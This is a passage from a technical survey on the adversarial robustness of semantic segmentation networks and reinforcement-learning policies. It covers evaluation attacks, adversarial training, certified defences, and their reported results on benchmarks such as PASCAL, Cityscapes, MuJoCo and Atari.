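At 4/255, the results of all the attacks are within 0.6 points of each other, so the true figure is probably not much lower. At 12/255, they differ by 26 points, and a figure from any one attack depends as much on the attack as on the network. Running the same attack for longer is a weaker check than comparing different attacks. Croce and colleagues extended SEA from 300 to 500 steps and gained only about 0.1 points, less than the combined Tsallis attacks later gained at the two larger budgets. Similar results can still mislead, because all these attacks follow gradients and gradient masking could defeat them all. SEA includes no black-box attack, and Croce and colleagues warn that it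 may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask their gradients.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. On Cityscapes, one setting of DAG lowered the mIoU of a DeepLabv3 network trained with DDC-AT only from 49.6% to 45.3%. The ten attacks together lowered it to 0.02%.

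No attack was best against every network. An attack that reduces the cosine similarity between the network's scores and the correct labels did the most damage to an ordinary DeepLabv3. The Jensen–Shannon attack was strongest against a version trained only on PGD-altered images. An attack that uses plain cross-entropy with a different optimiser was strongest against a version trained only on SegPGD-altered images. A poor loss can therefore still produce the strongest attack when paired with the right optimiser, so evaluators cannot safely leave out an attack just because it usually performs badly.

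Tests on ordinary networks no longer distinguish good attacks from bad ones at the usual budget of 8/255. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports an attack that lowers mIoU on PASCAL to below 3% in ten steps, but Gu and colleagues had already reached about 5% with ten steps of plain PGD. Differences between attacks show up mainly at smaller budgets and on resistant networks.

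Attack methods are less mature for other kinds of perturbation. In *SegPAR*, Song (2026) studied sparse attacks, which may change only a few pixels. A black-box attack often did more damage than one established white-box method and came close to another, even though both of those had access to the network's gradients. The white-box attacks still used cross-entropy, so they may be weak for the same reason as the early ℓ∞ attacks. Song concludes that sparse attacks on segmentation need stronger white-box methods.

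Even with a perfect attack, measured robustness would depend on the metric. The usual mIoU pools the pixels of each class over all the images, so large objects dominate it. Suppose a bird covers 9,900 pixels in one image and 100 in another. If an attack erases only the small bird, the pooled IoU for birds is still 99%, while the average of the two images' scores is 50%. Halmosi and colleagues found this pattern in one of the resistant PASCAL networks trained by Croce and colleagues. Under the ten attacks at 8/255, its pooled mIoU was 32.8% but its image-by-image average was only 13.2%, although the two scores had been almost equal on clean images. In the examples they show, the attacks removed small birds completely and left much of a large one.

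## 2020 to 2026: making segmentation networks resist

Adversarial training is the standard defence for segmentation networks, as it is for classifiers, but researchers needed several years to make it work. Early versions seemed to succeed because the attacks used to test them were too weak. Other researchers looked for guarantees that hold against every perturbation up to a given size, including those produced by future attacks.

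### Why the training costs more

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + η, y) ]

where the average runs over the training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so at each update the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current network and trains on the result. Each PGD step costs about as much as an ordinary update, so an attack of k steps makes training k + 1 times as expensive.

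Croce and colleagues note that a classifier can become robust on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after 50 epochs (passes through the training images) of training against a two-step attack. When they trained a segmentation network on PASCAL with the same settings, it labelled 93.4% of pixels correctly on clean images but 2.6% under attack at 4/255, the perturbation budget used in training. They attribute the failure to the attack being a harder problem for segmentation. Two steps cannot find perturbations that change most of the labels in an image, so the network probably learns to resist only the short attack. They needed five steps or many more epochs to get satisfactory results.

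Croce and colleagues tried training with the losses from SEA, their combination of three strong attacks, but gained nothing over cross-entropy. Those losses make good attacks because they give little weight to pixels that the network already gets badly wrong, but these are the pixels on which the network most needs correction during training.

### DDC-AT under stronger attacks

In 2021, Xu, Zhao and Jia published dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), which adds branches to the network during training and divides the pixels between them. It seemed to provide robustness with little loss of accuracy on clean images. In figures collected by *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a PSPNet trained this way had a clean mIoU of 76.0%, compared with 76.9% after ordinary training. Under three ten-step attacks at 8/255, its mIoU was between 23% and 27%, while the ordinary network's was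 at most 4%.

Croce and colleagues found that under SEA at 2/255, a quarter of that budget, the DDC-AT network labelled only 0.2% of the pixels correctly. SegPGD and CosPGD, with 300 steps each, had reduced its pixel accuracy to 3.9% and 7.1%, respectively.

Halmosi and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training batches, which in DDC-AT are half clean images and half altered ones. They tested networks trained on such batches by three methods, and their ten attacks together reduced every network's pixel accuracy to about 0.5% or less. They then repeated the simplest method, based on three-step PGD, with only altered images and all other settings unchanged. A PSPNet trained this way on PASCAL classified 39.3% of pixels correctly under attack, compared with 0.5% with the mixed batches.

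Making that network resistant lowered its clean mIoU from 66.7% to 24.3%. Its clean pixel accuracy was 79.3%, but labelling every pixel as background would have scored 74%. Of the pixels that show objects, the network labelled 40.6% correctly on clean images and 8.2% under attack.

The mixed batches cannot be the whole explanation, because Croce and colleagues trained only on altered images and their two-step training still failed. Robust classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy, so both results suggest testing a network harder when it appears robust without any such loss.

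### Starting from a robust classifier

Most segmentation networks combine a backbone, taken from a classifier already trained on ImageNet, with a decoder that turns the backbone's features into pixel labels. An ordinary backbone is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so adversarial training has to make it robust while also teaching the whole network to segment. Croce and colleagues' method, PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training), starts with a robust backbone, taken from a classifier that has already been through adversarial training. The decoder still starts from random weights, and the rest of the training stays the same.

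Their main PASCAL network combines a UPerNet decoder with a small ConvNeXt backbone. On clean images, it reaches a pixel accuracy of 92.7% and an mIoU of 75.9%, close to the 93.4% and 77.2% of an ordinary network. Under SEA at 8/255, its pixel accuracy falls to 71.7% and its mIoU to 34.6%, although the network was trained against perturbations of only 4/255. On ADE20K, the same design's pixel accuracy falls from 70.5% on clean images to 55.5% at 4/255, and its mIoU from 31.7% to 17.2%.

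The table shows how the starting point, the number of attack steps and the number of epochs affect the PASCAL network. The cost column gives the equivalent number of ordinary epochs, which is the number of epochs times k + 1. The last two columns give pixel accuracy and mIoU (in %) under SEA.

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
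| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |

With a robust backbone, 50 epochs of training work about as well as 300 with an ordinary one, so training takes as little as a sixth of the computation. On ADE20K, 32 epochs of PIR-AT gave better results under attack than 128 epochs from an ordinary backbone. These comparisons exclude the computation needed to make the classifier robust, but developers can download and reuse such classifiers.

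Robustness also depends on the network design. A PSPNet with an older ResNet-50 backbone, trained with PIR-AT, kept only 50.6% pixel accuracy and 11.2% mIoU at 8/255, a third of the UPerNet's mIoU. Much of the progress since DDC-AT may therefore come from newer networks rather than from the training method alone.

### Large objects survive and small ones vanish

Halmosi and colleagues tested two of these PASCAL networks and found that, under attack, they still segment large objects but often miss small ones. Pixel accuracy changes little when this happens, since missing a bird that fills 1% of a photograph lowers it by only one point. Background pixels also raise the score. Under attack, the larger network labeled 70.6% of all pixels correctly, but only 55.5% of the pixels that show objects.

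Pooled mIoU also gives more weight to large objects. Under attack, the smaller network from Croce and colleagues scored 32.8% on this measure, far above the 5.9% of a PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues had trained only on SegPGD-altered images. On the image-by-image average, the two were level, at 13.2% and 13.3%. The network from Croce and colleagues was still much better on clean images, with an image-by-image average of 74.1% compared with 36.1%.

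The training loss is a likely cause, though Halmosi and colleagues did not test this. The loss is a sum over every pixel, so an object of 10,000 pixels counts a hundred times as much as one of 100. Under attack, a car that relied on such a network might still detect the road but miss a distant pedestrian.

### A survey of 76 networks, and a new training method

Most segmentation networks in use have had no adversarial training. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes tests of 76 of them, from the U-Net of 2015 to recent designs, with 20 steps each of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, almost all failed completely. Newer networks label clean images better but are no more robust at this budget. Under an ℓ2 limit, some large ones kept part of their score, and networks with better clean scores tended to be more robust.

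Mask2Former was harder to attack than the other networks, but no more robust. It does not produce a separate loss for each pixel, so the testers could run only PGD against it, and at first it did slightly better than the others. When they then attacked it on ADE20K with 40 steps and a budget of 2/255, its mIoU fell to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for SegFormer, another recent network.

Researchers have continued to look for better attacks to train on. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, from January 2026, introduces EroSeg-AT, which starts with the pixels that are easiest to change. Its attack first targets correctly labelled pixels in which the network has less than 80% confidence. At step t, it raises the limit to

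τₜ = 1 − 0.2 · exp(−0.8t)

which gives 91% after one step and 96% after two, so the attack soon includes pixels with high confidence. It also gives object pixels more weight than background pixels (0.7 against 0.3). The idea is that mislabelled pixels deprive their more stable neighbours of the context that supports the correct label.

Networks trained with this attack averaged 30.86% mIoU with three attack steps in training and 34.00% with seven, across two network designs, two data sets and three test attacks. The paper compares these results with 28.65% and 31.53%, which are averages over four earlier methods. The best of the four, RP-PGD, reached about 29.8% and 32.7%, so the lead over it is little more than one point.

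It is also unclear how much of this robustness would hold under stronger attacks. The tests used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and PGD with 10 and 20 steps. On PASCAL, the DeepLabV3 trained with seven steps scored 39.9% after 10 steps of PGD and 26.6% after 20, so longer attacks would probably lower its score further. DDC-AT had similar scores under ten-step attacks and failed under SEA. EroSeg-AT also trains on a mix of clean and altered images, as did the networks that collapsed in Halmosi and colleagues' tests.

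### A vote for each pixel

With a certificate, there is no need to guess how much a better attack could do. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) produced the first certificates for large segmentation networks on real photographs. (This is not the Fischer whose 2017 attack erased people from street scenes.) It used randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes a vote. The technique comes from image classification, and researchers have also applied it to policies.

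The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. An attacker who adds a perturbation to the image shifts the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot change a great deal. If a class wins a share p of the votes, a perturbation of ℓ2 size r can lower that share at worst to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which means for every r below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the limit is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17.

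A segmentation has millions of such votes, and a few are always close. If one radius had to cover every pixel, a single unstable pixel would reduce that radius to zero. Fischer, Baader and Vechev therefore set a threshold τ and let the network abstain on any pixel where the winning class's share of the vote does not clearly exceed τ. The remaining pixels share the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ). The network abstains mostly at the boundaries between classes.

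### Two million tests at once

The true shares are unknown because the method can draw only finitely many noisy copies. It uses ten copies to guess each pixel's winning class, then draws new ones to test whether that class's true share exceeds τ. Each test can wrongly certify a pixel by chance. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so an error rate of 0.1% per test could produce about 2,100 such errors.

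The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With τ = 0.75 and 100 noisy copies, a pixel needs 89 votes to pass when tested alone and 98 after the correction for 2.1 million pixels.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev preferred the Holm correction, which sorts the pixels from strongest evidence to weakest and relaxes the requirement down the list. If 90% of the pixels have passed, the limit for the next one is ten times less strict, and 97 votes are enough. Under both corrections, the probability that the image contains no false certificate is at least 99.9%.

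A higher threshold certifies a larger radius but needs more copies. With τ = 0.95, even a unanimous vote from 100 copies is not enough evidence, so Fischer, Baader and Vechev used 500 copies.

### How far the guarantees reach

The table gives their results for 100 Cityscapes images, which the network processed at half resolution. They trained the network on noisy images so that it could cope with the noise in the vote.

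| Network | Certified ℓ2 radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Pixels without a label | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 96% | 76% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Trained on noise, no vote | – | 89% | 51% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Vote, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 54% | 6% | 76 |
| Vote, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |

Most of the loss in mIoU comes from training on noise. The vote lowers accuracy only slightly, because the network mostly abstains on pixels it would have labelled wrongly. Voting takes over a minute per image, however. On PASCAL Context, a more varied dataset with 59 classes, certified accuracy was 55% and mIoU was 22% at a radius of 0.17, while an ordinary network had 77% accuracy and 42% mIoU.

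These radii are tiny for images of this size. A Cityscapes image has 6.3 million colour values, and changing each by one brightness level produces a perturbation of ℓ2 size 9.8, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The largest radius that Fischer, Baader and Vechev certified on Cityscapes was 0.82, at a pixel accuracy of 77% and with 20% of the pixels unlabelled. That radius doesn't cover changing every value by even a tenth of a level, whereas the usual attack budget is eight levels. A certificate also guarantees only that a label will not change, so a certified label can still be wrong.

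Later work has tried to certify segmentations with less loss of accuracy, fewer abstentions and in less time. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) adds a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean the image before segmentation. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) replaces some abstentions with coarser labels. For example, if the votes are split between "car" and "truck", the method may still be able to certify "vehicle".

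*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) avoids the vote over noisy copies by using Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast the output can change with the input. The gap between a pixel's two highest scores gives its certified radius. This is the first certified segmentation method fast enough for real-time use, but the best smoothed networks still perform better when given a lot of computation.

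### Certificates against patches

An ℓ2 radius is no help against a printed patch, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, hide parts of the image instead of adding noise. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, works with any segmentation network and needs no retraining:

1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the largest patch to defend against.
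2. Make five masked copies, each showing every fifth column and hiding the rest, so that each column is visible in exactly one copy.
3. Fill in the hidden parts of each copy with an inpainting model, which guesses missing parts of a picture from what is visible.
4. Segment all five copies and take a majority vote at each pixel.

A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel, at least three will still agree after any such attack, so its label cannot change. On ADE20K, this method certified the correct label for 46% of the pixels against patches covering up to 0.5% of the image. However, the clean mIoU fell from 53.1% to 24.9% because each copy shows only a fifth of the real image.

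A weaker guarantee avoids that loss. The network labels the original image as usual, and the method compares those labels with the labels from copies that each have a different column hidden. At least one copy hides the patch completely, so if the patch has changed a label, the label from that copy will differ and the method raises an alert. Yatsura and colleagues certified 63% of pixels this way against patches covering up to 1% of the image. However, the method also raised false alerts on 20% of correctly labelled pixels in clean images, and an attacker could use a patch to trigger many more.

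Small objects again fare worst. The five-copy vote certified correct labels for an average of 41% of each class's pixels among classes that usually fill a large part of the image, such as road and sky, but only 13% across all classes. A patch can cover a small object completely, and then even a person could not tell what is behind it.

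## 2020 to 2026: making policies withstand false observations

Adversarial training was the first defence researchers tried on policies, as it was for image networks. They falsified some of the agent's observations during training, which otherwise proceeded as usual. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 on PPO agents that control simulated robots, using a training attack that searched for the false observation with the lowest V. The table gives each agent's average return without an attack, then its lowest average return across five kinds of attack.

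| Steps attacked in training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Half | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| All | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |

The robots that trained under attack barely learned to walk, so further attacks could do little to worsen their performance. A DQN agent trained with half its frames under attack scored 10 in Pong on clean screens, compared with 21 after ordinary training. Both agents lost every point under a ten-step PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness level.

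Unlike a classifier, an agent produces its own training data. If an attack topples a robot whenever it tries to walk, the robot gets little data from which to learn walking. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a strong attack can deprive the agent of the rewards it needs to learn from, while the agent learns little from a weak one.

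The attack that minimises V was also weak, so an agent that learned to resist it might still have failed against a stronger one. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained agents against a critic-guided attack, and these agents did learn to move. The four-legged Ant's return was 3,469 without an attack and −672 under the worst attack.

### No policy is best from every state

Some of the difficulty lies in the task itself, as the three-state example from the 2020 paper shows. In each state, the agent can move to the next state, which earns a reward of 1 in state 1, or stay, which earns a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3.

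Eight policies use neither memory nor randomness. Six of them choose different actions in different states, and the attacker reduces the return of all six to zero by reporting a state in which the agent would choose the wrong action. The table gives the discounted return under attack for the other two policies and for an agent that picks actions at random.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
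|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Pick at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No deterministic policy does at least as well as the random one from every state, which could not happen in an ordinary MDP. Staying gets twice as much reward as the random policy from states 2 and 3, so the random policy is not the best either. To match that reward, an agent must always stay when it observes either of those states. It must also stay when it observes state 1, because the attacker could otherwise falsely report state 1 and make it move. But an agent that always stays gets no reward from state 1, so no memoryless policy is best from all three states.

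A developer who knows where episodes begin can still choose between policies. If the three starting states are equally likely, always staying earns 66.7 on average and acting at random earns 50. The proof also does not cover agents with memory.

### How much return a small change in behaviour can cost

Zhang and colleagues also bounded the return that an attacker can take from a given policy. The bound uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If an attack changes the probabilities of two actions from 90% and 10% to 89% and 11%, the distance is 0.01. The bound is

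V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

where V and Ṽ are the values without an attack and under the worst one, R is the largest absolute reward for one step, and D is the largest distance the attacker can cause in any state.

With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of R · D is 19,802, so the bound allows a loss of up to 198R when D is 0.01. The discounted return lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200R, and the bound is uninformative once D exceeds about 0.0101.

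A sharper bound would not help much. Suppose an agent earns R at every step until it slips, and −R from then on. Without an attack, it never slips and its return is 100R. An attack that gives it a 1% chance of slipping at each step lowers the expected return to about −0.5R, a loss of 100.5R. Any bound based only on the change in action probabilities must therefore allow a loss of at least half the largest possible. The bound is a reason to make policies smoother, but it guarantees very little about the return.

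### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues turned this reasoning into SA-PPO, which adds a penalty to PPO's training loss. Total variation is hard to compute for most policies, so they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which limits it from above: D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2). For a policy that outputs an average action μ with a fixed random spread σ, equal in every direction, the penalty is

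κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖² / 2σ²

The sum runs over the states the agent has visited, and κ sets the weight of smoothness relative to reward. The attacked observations appear only in the penalty. The agent collects its experience from true observations, so the attack cannot stop it from finding rewards.

Training requires finding the worst observation ŝ for each state. One way is to take gradient steps with added noise. The other, convex relaxation, replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simple upper and lower limits, which give an upper bound on how far the output can move. Training then lowers this bound, which the true maximum cannot exceed. For DQN agents, the corresponding method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty if any observation within the budget makes another action's Q-value exceed the preferred action's or come too close to it.

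With the noisy gradient steps, the worst return rose from 884 to 6,074 on Humanoid and from 914 to 2,468 on Walker2d. Humanoid's return without an attack also rose, from 5,271 to 6,624. In the Atari game BankHeist, an SA-DQN agent trained with convex relaxation scored 1,232 under a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to one brightness level, compared with 56 for an ordinary agent.

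### Training against an attacker that learns

A smooth policy can still choose a dangerous route. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two agents walk home and one passes close to a bomb. Without an attack, both get home safely. A smoothness penalty may keep their responses to false observations equally small, but even a small error can be fatal for the agent near the bomb.

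To teach an agent to avoid such situations, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It trains two networks in turn:

1. Keep the attacker fixed. Run the agent on falsified observations and update it with PPO to raise its reward.
2. Keep the agent fixed. Run the attacker against it and update the attacker with PPO to lower the agent's reward.
3. Repeat, with one update for each side per round.

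The agent learns from the false observations throughout. When Zhang and colleagues let it learn from the true states instead, it performed worse.

They also gave the agent a memory, which had helped in their gridworld example. The memory was an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, and they trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps.

For each method, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's average return without an attack, then its worst return over six types of attack, including the learned attack.

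| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
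| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory alone gave little protection, and on HalfCheetah the agent with memory did slightly worse under attack than the one without. Memory helped consistently when the agent also trained against an attacker.

The benefit of the smoothness penalty depends on the robot. On Ant, which has 111 sensor readings, the penalty raised the worst return of ATLA with memory from 716 to 3,765, but on Walker2d it made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the two sources of weakness, with the penalty making the network less fragile and the learned attacker exposing flaws in the policy itself.

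SA-PPO alone can make a policy more robust but much worse when there is no attack. On HalfCheetah, it cut the return without an attack by about half, from 7,117 to 3,632. ATLA with memory and the penalty did better both with and without an attack. On Hopper, no value of κ made SA-PPO match ATLA, and at κ = 1 the return without an attack fell to 1,436.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

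Training a second network roughly doubles the cost, and on Atari screens the attacker's task can be harder to learn than the game. Liang and colleagues therefore replaced the attacker with a critic that estimates the return under attack. Their method, WocaR, first finds the set A(s) of actions that some false observation within the budget could make the agent take in state s. It then trains the critic to satisfy

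Q(s, a) = r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

Unlike an ordinary critic, this one estimates future reward on the assumption that the attack will continue. It can learn from experience the agent has already collected, so it needs no extra runs of the environment.

WocaR trains the policy to prefer actions that score well with this critic, and adds a smoothness penalty that counts more in important states. The penalty is weighted by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the state, which is similar to the preference gap that attackers used to decide when to attack. Convex relaxation gives a set that contains every action in A(s) and possibly others, so the estimate would never be too optimistic if the critic were exact. With a trained network, it could be.

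Liang and colleagues compared WocaR with SA-DQN and with RADIAL, which builds its training loss from bounds on the network's output. The table gives scores at a budget of three brightness levels. In the PA-AD attack, a learned director chooses which way to push the agent's actions.

| Training | Pong, PGD | Pong, PA-AD | BankHeist, no attack | BankHeist, PGD | BankHeist, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
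| DQN | −21 | −19 | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 18.7 | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 21 | 13.2 | 1,178 | 1,176 | 508 |
| WocaR | 21 | 19.7 | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

The three defences look almost equally good under PGD, but they perform differently under the planned attack, which lowers even the best one's BankHeist score by more than a third. Training took about 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL and 18 for WocaR. WocaR needed half as many training steps as ATLA on three of the four robots.

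### Guarantees for actions and for returns

Convex relaxation can also certify that no attack within the budget will change an agent's action, by showing that the agent would prefer the same action at every observation the budget allows. With a budget of one brightness level, Zhang and colleagues certified 100% of their SA-DQN agents' actions during test games of Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

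When every action in a game is certified, the attacker cannot change the game, so the score is certified too. This argument fails if even one action is uncertified. Liang and colleagues point out that an attack may lead the agent into states where it is far more vulnerable, and certificates for the states it normally visits do not cover these. Zhang and colleagues consider certifying the return infeasible for most tasks because the environments are too complex.

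Randomised smoothing, which had already produced certificates for segmentation, is another way to make policies robust. *CROP* (2021) averages an agent's Q-values over many copies of the observation, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are q₁ and q₂, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)] can change the agent's choice of action. With q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, that limit is 0.29σ.

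*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2021) aims to certify the return of a whole episode. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before acting. Suppose first that the attacker fixes the perturbations for all steps in advance. They can then be joined into one long list and treated as a perturbation of a single image, so the formula for a pixel's vote applies again. If the agent reaches some target score with probability p without an attack, it still reaches that score with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) under an attack with a total ℓ2 size of r.

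The budget r covers the entire episode. Perturbations of size 0.01 at each of 500 steps have a combined size of 0.01 · √500, or about 0.22. With σ = 0.2, an agent that succeeds in 95% of its noisy episodes would have a guaranteed success rate of about 70% under these perturbations.

Real attackers compute each perturbation from the current state, which depends on the agent's earlier actions and therefore on the earlier noise. An attacker might leave the observations alone while the noise is already harming the agent, and use the perturbation budget only when the agent is doing well. The shift then varies with the noise, so the noisy observations no longer follow the same Gaussian distribution around a new centre, and the simple proof does not apply. Kumar and colleagues had to prove a new version of the underlying statistical result to cover such adaptive attackers.

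### What robust training changes

In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) examined how SA-DQN training changes an agent's weaknesses. In one experiment, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's preferred action, then split the perturbation into fine patterns and coarse ones, in which brightness changes gradually across the screen. For robustly trained agents, the perturbations contained more of the coarse patterns. The training had reduced the agents' sensitivity to fine patterns but may have left them more exposed to coarse ones.

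Another experiment set each pixel of the screen to zero in turn and used the agent's own Q function to measure how much value it would lose from the action it then chose. To measure how widely this sensitivity was spread, Korkmaz divided the ℓ1 norm of the resulting map by its ℓ2 norm. If k pixels mattered equally and the others not at all, the ratio would be √k. In Pong, the ratio was 49.8 for the ordinary agent and 1.95 for the robust one, equivalent to a drop from about 2,500 equally important pixels to about four. In BankHeist, it fell from 38.4 to 4.9. In RoadRunner, the robust agent also depended on a column of the screen that hardly affected the ordinary one.

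The ratio does not measure how large the losses are, so a concentrated weakness is not necessarily a worse one. Blacking out a pixel can also change it by far more than the budget that SA-DQN trains for. The map therefore shows that the weaknesses moved, but not that an attacker with a small budget could exploit the new ones.

Korkmaz also reports changing the robust agents' actions with perturbations smaller than one brightness level, and concludes that the attack overcomes the certified defence. A correctly computed certificate cannot fail in this way, so the actions that changed must have lacked one. More than half of the actions in RoadRunner had no certificate, and the version of SA-DQN that trains with PGD instead of convex relaxation had none in any of the four games. This is a reason to check which actions have certificates before calling an agent certified.

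### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Most of these methods train with the same perturbation budget everywhere. Schott and colleagues argue that the right budget depends on where the agent is. An agent in open terrain can lose almost all its information and still recover, but on a narrow bridge it has to cross, the same attack makes the task impossible and the agent learns nothing.

Their reward-preserving attacks adjust the strength from state to state. An attack qualifies if an agent that had adapted to it could still earn at least

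Q_worst + α · (Q_clean − Q_worst)

where Q_clean is the best return available without an attack and Q_worst the best available under the strongest one. If these are 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave a return of 68 within reach.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a robot, so another critic estimates the return for each attack strength. At each step, the trainer checks 40 candidate strengths and finds the largest that meets the condition. It draws the actual strength at random from a distribution that stays below this limit 99% of the time. The average draw is about a fifth of the limit, so the agent mostly faces mild attacks and occasionally a severe one.

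Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. They took an agent already trained for 20 million steps, trained it under attack for another 30 million, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength resisted attacks of that strength but did worse at others. Agents trained at strengths drawn uniformly at random resisted a wider range. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 did better than the agent trained at random strengths at every strength tested, and also without an attack.

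The evidence for worst-case robustness is weaker. The main test used the same single-step gradient attack as the training, and the two other attacks were also simple. None of the tests used a learned attacker, the kind of attack that had exposed the weaknesses of earlier defences.

### Acting on the worst possibility

An agent can also protect itself at the moment of decision. Sun and Zheng's belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, from 2024, assumes that the agent knows the attacker's budget. The agent keeps a list of the states it might really be in and updates it at every step:

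1. Remove every state that could not have produced the current observation within the budget.
2. For each action, find its lowest Q-value over the remaining states.
3. Take the action whose lowest value is highest.
4. Replace each state on the list with the states that the action could lead to.

Training uses the same worst-case reasoning to learn the Q-values, so it was unclear whether the robustness came from the learned values or from the rule for choosing actions. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) separated the two by training one agent with the original method and another that collected its experience the same way but learned ordinary Q-values. They then tested each set of values with both the cautious rule and the usual greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value as if the observation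 were correct.

Their main test used a board of 5 × 5 squares. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for hitting the bomb. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The attacker may report a neighbouring square as the agent's position. The table gives average returns over 500 random seeds. The last column averages each seed's lowest return across 21 trained attackers and the case without an attack.

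| Learned values | Rule for acting | No attack | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Cautious | −687 | −744 |
| Ordinary, from cautious experience | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary, from cautious experience | Cautious | −732 | −848 |

Most of the improvement under attack came from the cautious rule. With pessimistic values, it beat the greedy rule on 89.6% of seeds. Training under attack made little difference if the agent then acted greedily.

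On this board, however, the defence does nearly as much harm as the attack. Without an attacker, the agent with pessimistic values and the cautious rule reached the 1,000-step limit in about 70% of episodes. It usually had three or four squares on its list, and near the bomb at least one of them made every useful move look dangerous. For 268 of the 500 seeds, its worst result came without an attack.

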